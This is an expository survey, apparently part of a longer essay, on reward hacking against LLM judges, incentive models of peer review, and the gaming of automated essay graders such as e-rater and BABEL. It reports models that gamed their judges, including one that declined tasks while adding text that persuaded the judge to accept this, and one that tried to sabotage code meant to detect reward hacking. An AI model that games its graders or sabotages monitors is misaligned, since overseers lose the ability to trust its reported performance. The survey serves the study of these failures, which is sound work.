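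Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole; in the second, it inferred a claim that the answer never made; and in the third, it accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific point. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. Training seems to have produced more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds.

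A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with that judge on 85.8% of prompts. When it compared the answers without rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

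About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. This is the omitted-attribute problem from the previous section. It is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not all the ways an answer can mislead. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between these changes and the rubrics correlational. They did not retrain with reweighted rubrics, they ran each configuration only once, and their ratings without rubrics came from models, not human readers.

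An optimiser can find such gaps without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the program made the model open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. This raised the score without improving the explanations. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the small sample that the developers used to tune it, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

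### When the independent judge is fooled too

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and calls it reward hacking when training pressure builds up on the bias. Nobody can observe that bias directly, so researchers compare judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a widening gap between their scores as the sign of hacking. A judge that is always half a point too generous doesn't affect this test, because a constant bias doesn't make the gap widen.

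The test assumes that the stronger judge does not share the weakness that the model is learning to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the stronger judge did share it. As in the OpenAI experiments, they chose a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and trained smaller judges to copy its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, called *reasoning judges*, wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained language models against each judge.

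Most models trained against judges without reasoning eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. For models trained against reasoning judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
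|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Diverged from training score |
| The same, given rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Diverged from training score |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Diverged from training score |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose with training score |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose with training score |

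A judge's agreement on ordinary answers, which developers usually use to validate it, did not predict the outcome. Two judges with almost identical agreement scores, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the rising gold score did not reflect better quality. In the case they describe in most detail, a model with 8 billion parameters had learned to decline the task and add text that led the judge to accept declining as correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it still worked. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so text that fools one fools the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had cautioned that its curves might break down once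 models could actively manipulate a proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compared the model's answers with a baseline's on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the small model won about 90% of its comparisons while avoiding the writing itself. That put it just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder general prompts it won only 39.1%, although a version trained on pairwise comparisons reached 86.2%. Two other starting models did not do as well on the benchmark, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always have this effect.

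### Fiction written for machines

In August 2025 Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued that GPT-5's prose sounded literary but was often nonsense. He suggested that OpenAI had optimised the model to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent.

Heilig later tested how the models judge writing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report, describes how he started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain, then added more and more bodily imagery, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He repeatedly asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality out of 10. They consistently rated nonsense versions higher, even with their reasoning features on. The work had not yet been peer reviewed. Heilig also noticed that GPT had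 begun to call some of his earlier test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them.

These tests are evidence of which writing the models grade highly, and they show that a model trained on such grades would be rewarded for writing this way. They can't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on such grades, because the writer and the judge might both favour ornate prose simply from having learned from similar text. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher, told AFP he doubted that human judgement is very different, but thought the effect left processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation". He gave the example of journals that use LLMs to review submissions.

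*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests a related idea. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing as a judge, the two effects would reinforce each other, and a more original writer would gain nothing. The study tracked models through the stages of training and found that their writing changed much more reliably than their preferences as judges. No trained judge preferred the more predictable of two stories more than its base model did. This counts against one version of the feedback loop, but it leaves Heilig's conjecture open because his conjecture involves nonsense, which is hardly predictable prose. The study also found that every trained judge failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative, while both base models passed. A developer who puts the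 word "creative" in a grading instruction may therefore be rewarding something other than creativity.

Some training studies report better results. In *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025), an LLM-based reward for creative association correlated at 0.78 with human creativity ratings on a sample of stories. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdicts and reports "excellence rates" of 92% to 97% on three metrics, with a marginal decrease on ordinary requests. Training against an LLM judge can therefore probably improve a weak writer in some ways. These results don't show how long such training keeps improving the writing, because a correlation of 0.78 on a sample is compatible with any of the outcomes in the previous section. To find out, researchers would need readers to rate stories from successive stages of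 training without knowing which stage each story came from.

### Systems that write papers

Programs that write research papers raise the same problem, because the quality of their papers has to be judged somehow. In *CycleResearcher* (2024), Weng and colleagues trained one model to write papers and another, CycleReviewer, to review them, and used the reviewer's scores to decide which papers the next round of training would favour. They validated the reviewer by having it predict the scores of real conference submissions, and its average error was about 27% smaller than an individual human reviewer's. The trained writer's papers then scored 5.36 in simulated review, against 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers.

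CycleReviewer's accuracy on human papers is little evidence that the 5.36 score is reliable, because the papers that received that score came from a model whose training had adapted it to CycleReviewer. Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how badly this kind of validation can mislead.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu et al., Nature, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. Its automated reviewer mainly evaluates finished papers and does not train the model that writes them, so it puts much less pressure on the model to write for the judge. Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's verdicts with conference decisions. They also submitted three manuscripts to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The sample is small, and workshops accept a larger share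 of submissions than the main conference, but the human reviewers' scores played no part in building the system.

### Does reward hacking spread?

A model that learns to game one judge may also learn a more general tendency to game. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of mostly harmless gaming, in which the answer satisfies a stated grading method but not the user's purpose. The models then gamed new tasks and, given a choice, preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1, one of the models, also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. However, the models learned by imitating written examples rather than by discovering the tricks through reward.

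MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. Once the model began to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. In 12% of runs of one test, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, though the cheating continued. This suggests that the harm depends partly on how the model learns to interpret cheating, and that a model trained to flatter a judge of prose need not become generally untrustworthy. Both experiments were designed to produce gaming, so neither shows how often ordinary training has this effect.

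Gaming can also make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored. Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done it honestly, counting it as a success assumes it could, and leaving it out changes the mix of tasks behind the estimate. More runs of the same kind would not settle which figure is right, because on the cheated tasks the model never made the honest attempt that METR wanted to measure.

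## When do authors improve the work, and when only the score?

Training pushes a model towards whatever its judge rewards, but a human author can choose what to work on. In the week before a deadline, an author may have time for another experiment or another rewrite, but rarely both. An author who knows how the paper will be scored can work out which would raise the score more. Economists were the first to study this kind of choice, using teachers and employees as examples, and computer scientists later studied it in people whom algorithms classify.

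### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect what standardised tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if part of the work is easy to measure and people respond strongly to pay.

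Their clearest example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and careless work is worth nothing. An hour of effort is equally hard for the builder whether it goes into speed or care. If the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the builder stops taking care, because time spent on care earns no bonus. Under a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do some work without extra pay, so the builder will divide that work as the owner asks.

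When the tasks compete less directly, the best contract is a compromise. If the owner can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, their formula reduces to

best reward per unit of measured work = *B*₁ − *B*₂*D*

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and *D* is the amount of unmeasured work that a unit of measured work displaces. If *B*₁ is 3, *B*₂ is 4 and *D* is one half, the best reward is 1, even though the measured work is worth 3. If *D* is 1, the best reward is −1, so the owner should discourage the measured work, although it is useful, because it displaces more valuable work. If the two tasks support each other, *D* is negative and the reward should be higher than 3.

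A selective conference can't reward every paper equally, as a fixed wage would, because it has to choose among them. But the formula still applies to its rubric. Many researchers recheck their proofs and look for bugs even though no reviewer will know. If the rubric gives more weight to the number of experiments, they spend less time on that checking, even if the grader counts experiments perfectly.

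### Rules that change behaviour

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. A school could use this to select pupils, but only until parents found out and bought books just to get their children in. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turns this example into a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant, who knows the rule, can change the features it uses and does so if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury tries to classify people correctly by their original features. Suppose that any family will buy up to 49 books to get a child accepted, and that the school wants children from homes that had at least 100. It should require 149, because only families that started with 100 or more will reach that number. The school then makes the right decisions, but a family with exactly 100 books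 must buy 49 that it doesn't want.

The same reasoning applies to polish. If every author can add a point by rewriting, a conference can raise its threshold by a point and accept the same papers as before, except that it rejects good papers whose authors didn't rewrite. This correction also requires the conference to know how much effort rewriting takes, and that effort must be similar for everyone. Hardt and colleagues prove that without restrictions on how effort varies, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal rule is intractable, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

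Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because it considers them likely to default, which makes default more likely. The usual response to such shifts is to retrain the model on new data, but this changes behaviour again. If people respond mildly enough to each change and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, the process converges on a *performatively stable* model, one that stays the same when retrained on the data it causes. Otherwise, it may never converge. Even a stable model may not be the most accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. With both of the example's parameters set to 0.2, ignoring the feedback gives a forecast slope of 0.2, and repeated retraining moves it to 0.24,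 then 0.248, and eventually 0.25. The slope with the smallest error is 0.33, because a steeper slope makes the coin more predictable.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this framework assumes behaviour changes smoothly with the model and doesn't require a model of what people want. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the framework as Goodhart's law under a new name, because a prediction that changes the world can make itself true as well as false. Stability wouldn't mean much for a grader of manuscripts, because a conference could retrain its LLM reviewer every year on new papers and human ratings until it predicted the ratings well, and by then every author might be writing for the LLM.

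### When no weighting rewards the real work

Hardt and colleagues score Jury on how people were before they responded to the rule, so an author who runs a missing experiment because the rule rewards it gets no credit in their model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat some responses as improvement and others as gaming. They quote Daniel Koretz, who writes about educational testing and lists seven kinds of test preparation, from teaching more and working harder to coaching and cheating. A rule whose outcome no one could influence would prevent cheating, but it would also remove the incentive to study.

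In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator can't see the effort, only *features* that increase with it, and combines these into a score. The question is whether any scoring rule makes the person choose the activity that the evaluator wants. Suppose that an author has three ways to spend a day, with these invented effects on what a judge sees:

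| One day spent on | Visible evidence | Polish | Score with equal weights | Score with evidence weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experiments | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Rewriting | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Restating old evidence as if it were new | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

We first consider only experiments and rewriting. With weight *w*₁ on evidence and *w*₂ on polish, a day of experiments adds 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ to the score and a day of rewriting adds 5*w*₂. Experiments add more if *w*₁ is more than 4/3 of *w*₂. A conference that weights the two features equally therefore encourages rewriting, and it can correct this by giving evidence more weight.

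That correction fails if authors can restate old evidence. Restating scores 4*w*₁ + 2*w*₂, which is *w*₁ + *w*₂ more than experiments score, so it scores higher under any positive weights. A worried conference would probably increase the weight on evidence, which would widen the gap.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version using *substitutability*, the least effort, spread over any activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of the wanted activity does. Three-quarters of a day of restating gives 3 units of evidence and 1.5 of polish, so the substitutability of experiments here is 0.75. Whenever it is below 1, the author can replace the wanted activity and use the time saved to raise the score further, so an author who maximises the score does none of the wanted activity. The proof covers every rule in which better features never lower the score and there is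 always some feature whose improvement raises it. It doesn't cover a plain pass mark, because an author who can already pass gains nothing from the time saved. If substitutability is exactly 1, some weighted sum of the features makes the author put all effort into the wanted activity. So if no weighted sum works, no more complex formula that meets the same conditions will work either.

A combination of activities can also make reweighting fail, even if no single activity beats experiments on both features. Suppose the judge counts a day of restating as 4 units of evidence and no polish. Three-quarters of a day of restating and a fifth of a day of rewriting then give 3 units of evidence and 1 of polish, the same as a day of experiments, in 0.95 days. No weights make experiments score highest, because experiments beat restating only if *w*₂ is larger than *w*₁, and beat rewriting only if *w*₁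 is larger than 4/3 of *w*₂. If the judge counts a day of restating as 3.5 units of evidence instead, the combination takes about 1.06 days and reweighting works again. For example, weights of 10 on evidence and 6 on polish give 36 points for a day of experiments, 35 for restating and 30 for rewriting.

Real work does best against gaming when it improves several things the judge measures at once. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, an hour of studying might add 2 points each to a pupil's test and homework marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to only one of them. Cheating is the fastest way to raise either mark, but a teacher who weights the two suitably can still make studying the better choice. Running an experiment similarly produces code, logs and raw data as well as text for the manuscript, and an author would have to fake each separately. A judge that reads only the manuscript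 can't make use of this.

Reweighting a rubric fails to improve the work when imitating substance takes less effort than producing it on everything the judge can measure. To make experiments worthwhile for authors, a conference has to let the judge measure something that is harder to imitate, or make imitation take more effort.

Most researchers also care about being right, so the prediction that an author will run no experiments is too strong for them. The model also assumes that the author knows the scoring rule and always wants a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes both assumptions. Its agents may misunderstand the rule, and they want only a reasonably high chance of passing, which is closer to what an author submitting to a conference faces.

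### One judge in every decision

In *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*, machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder considers what happens if a conference replaces one of a paper's three human reviewers with an LLM. In his example, the conference accepts a paper if at least two of the three reviews are positive, and each human review of a borderline paper is a coin toss. With three human reviewers, the paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. If the author knows that the LLM will like the paper, that chance rises to 75%, because the paper is rejected only if both humans dislike it, which happens a quarter of the time. If the LLM is certain to dislike the paper, both humans must like it, and the chance falls to 25%.

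The example extends to papers that are not borderline. If each human accepts independently with probability *p*, a certain yes from the LLM makes acceptance more likely than a certain no by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the probability that the two humans disagree. A weak paper with *p* = 0.2 has about a 10% chance with three human reviewers, but 36% if the LLM's approval is guaranteed. Wilder says his example should not be taken literally, and real authors will rarely be certain of the LLM's review, but they can gain without certainty. Raising the chance of a positive LLM review from 50% to 70% gives the borderline paper a 60% chance of acceptance.

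Wilder expects some authors to attack the LLM deliberately, but he worries more about ordinary researchers. A reviewer has to judge which questions matter and which methods are rigorous, so an LLM reviewer will in effect favor some questions and methods over others. Authors will discover what it favors and may choose their research to suit it. This would affect which experiments researchers run, as well as how they word their manuscripts.

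The advantage of tailoring a paper to the LLM shrinks as more authors do it. A conference has limited space, so its threshold rises once most papers suit the LLM, leaving authors who haven't adapted worse off. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models manuscript polishing as a rat race in which the editor accepts a fixed share of submissions. When every author polishes equally, the acceptance rate stays the same and the effort is wasted.

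A conference might test an LLM reviewer by checking how well it agrees with human reviewers on past papers. Poor agreement can show that the LLM is a bad reviewer, but Wilder argues that even excellent agreement would not be enough, because researchers had no reason to write those papers for the LLM. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the test measures the model's error on data produced under the old rule, while the conference needs to know its error on data that the new rule will produce.

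Human reviewers have preferences too, but each sees only a few papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews. Someone who wrote four of those reviews influenced about one submission in 4,900, so an author would gain little by studying that person's tastes. An LLM that reviewed every paper would influence all of them. Whoever trained it and wrote its instructions would shape its preferences, and so would have more power over research than any one person normally has.

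Authors can also resubmit an unusual paper elsewhere and may get more sympathetic human reviewers. If the paper has a 20% chance of acceptance at each conference, it has a 59% chance of getting into at least one of four. If each conference replaces one of its three reviewers with the same LLM, and the LLM always dislikes the paper, that chance falls to 29%. These figures assume that the human reviews are independent. If most people in a field dislike the same kind of work, resubmission helps less and the difference between human reviewers and an LLM is smaller.

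### When checking becomes scarce

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models how authors shift effort from truth to appearances when reviewers can't check everything. A paper has a true value *T*. With probability *q*, reviewers verify its claims and score it at *T*. Otherwise they judge by appearances and score it at *T* + Δ, where the error Δ averages zero and is independent of *T*.

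The value of *q* depends on the capacity for checking claims. Verification pressure, Λ, is the effort needed to check every claim divided by the effort available, and *q* is 1/Λ, or 1 if Λ is below 1. A conference with 10,000 claims that take five hours each to check, and 25,000 hours available, has Λ = 2 and verifies half of the claims. If AI tools double the number of claims, it verifies a quarter.

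An author spends a share *e* of effort on truth and the rest on appearances, and chooses *e* to maximise

*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)γ(1 − *e*)

The function *f*(*e*) is the return on effort *e* put into truthful work, and each added unit of effort raises it by less than the one before. Effort put into appearances returns γ per unit when nobody checks, so its expected return is (1 − *q*)γ per unit, where *q* is the probability of a check. When the best choice is to divide effort between the two, one more unit returns the same on either, so *f*′(*e*) = (1 − *q*)γ. If (1 − *q*)γ is at least *f*′(0), even the first unit of truthful effort returns no more than it would on appearances, and the author puts no effort into truthful work.

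For example, if *f*(*e*) = 2*e* − *e*² and γ = 3, the author puts all effort into truth when reviewers verify every claim, a quarter of it when they verify half, and none when they verify a third or fewer. Authors at the conference whose claims doubled have therefore gone from putting a little effort into truth to putting in none.

Its scores may still look reliable. You and colleagues derive the correlation between score and true value as

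ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*)

where *r* is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of *T*. With *r* = 0.1 and a quarter of claims verified, the correlation is 0.97, although authors in the example have stopped working on truth. The correlation shows only how well the scores rank the papers that authors submit. It says nothing about how good those papers could have been.

The formula fits a score that blends verified and unverified judgement in fixed proportions. If reviewers verify some papers and not others, as the assumption is worded, the factor (1 − *q*)² should be 1 − *q*. The correlation in the example then falls slightly, to 0.96, and the result about effort does not change.

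You and colleagues also use the model to argue against training LLM reviewers to match human scores. Those scores come from reviewers who had too little time to check, so an LLM trained to match them learns to reward the same appearances. If the LLM also makes papers easier to produce and reviewers easier to please, it increases both the number of claims and γ.

The paper then calls collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if checking capacity stays fixed while claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. The theorem alone doesn't establish this. Since 1 − *q* can't exceed 1, the condition for collapse can never hold if γ is smaller than *f*′(0). With γ = 1 in the example above, authors still put half their effort into truth even if nobody checks. The prediction therefore depends on appearances becoming steadily more rewarding than real research. AI tools that run experiments could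 also raise the rewards of real research, but the model leaves this out. The paper proposes ways to estimate Λ and *r* at real conferences, but it has no estimate of γ.

In this model, reviewers check as much as they can. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* builds on it by letting reviewers decide how carefully to assess a paper, while authors choose between exploratory research and research aimed at acceptance. Superficial reviewing makes acceptance-oriented research more rewarding. If that research adds to reviewers' workload, superficial reviewing becomes more attractive. When both effects are strong enough, the same rules can lead to two stable outcomes, one with exploration and careful review and the other with neither. In the worse outcome, an author who switches to exploratory work gains little and a reviewer who switches to careful reading only works harder, so nobody changes first.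 A temporary push could have lasting effects if it gets enough people to switch at once. The numerical results use illustrative inputs, so they don't show which outcome any real conference is close to.

### Do human reviewers create the same incentives?

Removing LLMs from peer review would not remove the incentive to write for the judge, since authors have arguably always written for reviewers. Wilder accepts that the system already favours consensus over unconventional ideas. Liu, Wang and colleagues define their strategies so that both people and machines can adopt them. They also cite an experiment by Boudreau and others (2016) in which human evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

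Hakobyan concludes that careful human reading encourages polishing, because in that model polish can influence only a reviewer who reads the paper. A reviewer who submits an AI-generated report without reading contributes pure noise, so the more reviewers do this, the less authors gain from polishing. You et al. predict the opposite, that appearances matter more when reviewers check less. The two models differ in what they assume about a careless review. Pure noise seems a poor description of a report by an LLM that has been given the manuscript. The rewording that raised one paper's score from 3 to 6 shows that such a report can respond strongly to presentation. If that is typical, authors would gain more from polishing when reviewers hand their reviews to an LLM.

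Authors can also practise on LLM reviewers more easily than on human ones. Authors who guess which model a conference uses can have it grade as many drafts as time and money allow, which they can't do with the people assigned to review their paper.

This predictability could help good research too. If an LLM reliably detects a missing control, an author can count on credit for adding one, while a human reviewer might never mention the control. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition applies to either kind of judge, so the comparison depends on which is easier to satisfy with an imitation. A specialist who knows the datasets may recognise old evidence presented as new. An LLM may miss that but catch an inconsistency between two tables that a tired specialist would overlook.

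Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human evaluators were more likely to select the proposals that humans rated as more novel, while GPT-4o was not. Humans supplied both the novelty ratings and one set of selections, so some of the difference may only mean that people agree with one another about what is new.

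## What do automated graders reward besides quality?

Students wrote for machine graders before any language model could review a research paper. Ellis Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains that Page called the target, the quality he wanted to measure, a *trin* and the proxy, which a computer could count, a *prox*. Page's example was diction. A computer couldn't tell whether a word was apt, but it could count words that weren't on a list of common ones, which students with good diction probably use more often.

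### What the essay engines counted

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE graduate admission test, began using its e-rater engine on GRE essays in 2008, alongside human readers. According to Perelman, e-rater judged vocabulary by how rare and how long the words were, and organisation and development by the number of paragraphs and their average length. Other features covered grammar, spelling and style. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, reports that only two features depended on the essay question. Both compared an essay's vocabulary with that of high- and low-scoring essays on the same question.

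ETS used regression to choose the weights that brought the weighted sum of features closest to the scores human readers had given thousands of essays. This works when people write in good faith. In a short timed test, a fluent writer with something to say tends to write more than a struggling one, so length is evidence of quality even though it doesn't itself make an essay good.

The same method gives the largest gains for faking the most informative features. Suppose an engine predicts quality from length alone, and the two correlate at 0.6 among ordinary essays. If both are measured in standard deviations, the best-fitting weight on length is also 0.6, so padding an essay by one standard deviation without improving it raises its predicted quality by 0.6. If the correlation were 0.3, the same padding would raise it half as much.

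On ordinary GRE essays, e-rater agreed with a human reader about as well as two human readers agreed with each other, even without the two vocabulary comparisons. The ETS researchers concluded that human readers had given little weight to content, but I don't think this follows. Comparing vocabularies is a poor way to measure content, so adding it to the engine would make little difference even if readers cared about content a lot. And if people who reason well also tend to write well, an engine that measures only the writing can predict a score that depends on both.

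### Essays written to fool the engine

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited writing experts to try to trick an early version of e-rater and told them how it worked, including some of the cue words it used. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. For each of two questions, they were to write one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who knew the study's general aim but not what each writer intended, then scored the essays on the same six-point scale.

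Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Six beat the readers' average by only half a point, which may be noise, but 20 beat it by a point or more, including three by at least three points. The writers were much worse at getting e-rater to underrate an essay, succeeding in 10 of 24 attempts. An author can always add more of the features an engine counts, but a skilled writer may find it hard to write a good essay without any of them.

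The largest errors came from essays that repeated paragraphs exactly or with small changes. Rambling or illogical essays also scored too high if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

| Essays | Correlation between two human readers | Correlation between a human reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, arguing for a position | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GRE, analysing an argument | 0.79 | 0.76 |
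| TOEFL (a test of English for non-native speakers) | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Essays written to mislead e-rater | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

The last row shows that the human readers agreed on these essays more than on ordinary ones, so the essays weren't unusually hard to grade. The comparison isn't exact, because the other rows come from a later version of e-rater. But Wendler and Bridgeman also describe a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students by the same ETS team. In it, replacing one of two human readers with e-rater hardly weakened the link between essay scores and other signs of writing ability. So the early version of e-rater seems to have worked fairly well until people wrote essays to fool it.

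ETS added flags that send repetitive essays to human readers. For the GRE, it uses e-rater only to check the first human reader's score. If the two scores disagree, a second human reads the essay. The final score always comes from people, so fooling e-rater doesn't directly raise a student's score.

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates went further and built the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its sentences reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." They based the design on ETS's published description of e-rater and finished it in four weeks, meeting weekly. The essays got high scores from all four engines they could access. On ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, e-rater gave 16 of 38 essays the top score of 6, and none got less than 4. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays were between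 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. Without the lengths of the other 22, we can't tell how much length contributed to the scores.

BABEL showed that an essay could score highly without meaning anything, although nobody can run it in an exam room, and on the real GRE a human would have read the result. An earlier ETS experiment had suggested that the scoring engine was more robust, because replacing common words with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly. But Perelman points out that the experiment changed just 5% of the words and altered only vocabulary, while BABEL exploited several features at once.

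ETS responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) by its researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor. They report that e-rater can flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of good-faith essays, and they caution that this is only one gaming strategy. Perelman objects that the flag detects his program but leaves the weakness it exploits in place. Apart from the flag, the updated engine still gave BABEL's nonsense essays 3s and 4s on GRE-style questions and almost entirely 5s on a TOEFL-like question. A student who memorises rare words and pads the essay would get some of the same benefit without triggering the flag.

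In 2020 pupils discovered a much cruder weakness in Edgenuity, an online teaching platform. The Independent reported that a boy was in tears after getting 50 out of 100 for his first short history answer. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, found by trial and error that two full sentences followed by a list of possible keywords got full marks every time. She said he went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". Other pupils got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, a summary of an article in The Verge. More than 20,000 American schools used the platform, though short answers were a small part of the work.

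The writers in the ETS experiment had a description of the engine, and Perelman had its published documentation, but Simmons had only the marks on her son's homework. Keeping a scoring rule secret is therefore weak protection when authors can submit work repeatedly and see the score.

### Biases and exploits

On GRE essays from mainland China, e-rater gave scores more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. Perelman suggests that grammar is part of the reason. Mandarin has no articles, and the classroom version of e-rater detected only about 40% of article errors, so it may have missed mistakes that human readers noticed. ETS researchers he quotes suggested that the gap might also arise because Chinese coaching schools had students memorise long, well-formed passages. E-rater would reward the grammar and structure of such a passage even when it was somewhat off topic,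 which a human would notice.

The grammar explanation describes a *bias*, which distorts scores without anyone intending it. The coaching explanation is closer to an *exploit*, which requires an author who responds to the judge. In Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, essays from Taiwan, where Mandarin is also the main language, showed no such gap. This counts against article errors as the whole explanation and fits coaching better, although students from the two places may also differ in how well they know English. Even coaching isn't clearly an exploit of e-rater, because the schools may have been preparing students for human readers, and e-rater may have rewarded that preparation more than those readers did.

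The distinction between biases and exploits matters because researchers find them in different ways. Comparing the judge's scores with those of human readers across groups or styles reveals a bias in ordinary work, but may not reveal an exploit. Hardly anyone repeats the same paragraph several times in an honest essay, so a test on honest essays would not have revealed that e-rater rewarded this. Some biases can't become exploits because the author can't control the feature the judge favours.

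### What changed when the grader could read

An LLM can summarise an argument and object to it, which no feature counter could do, and it can usually tell an answer from a list of keywords. This removes the simplest weaknesses, but an LLM's score may still not depend on the whole text. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an empty manuscript to three existing reviewing systems running on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. Two reported that the paper was missing. The third, LLM Review, praised the manuscript's novel methodology and good writing.

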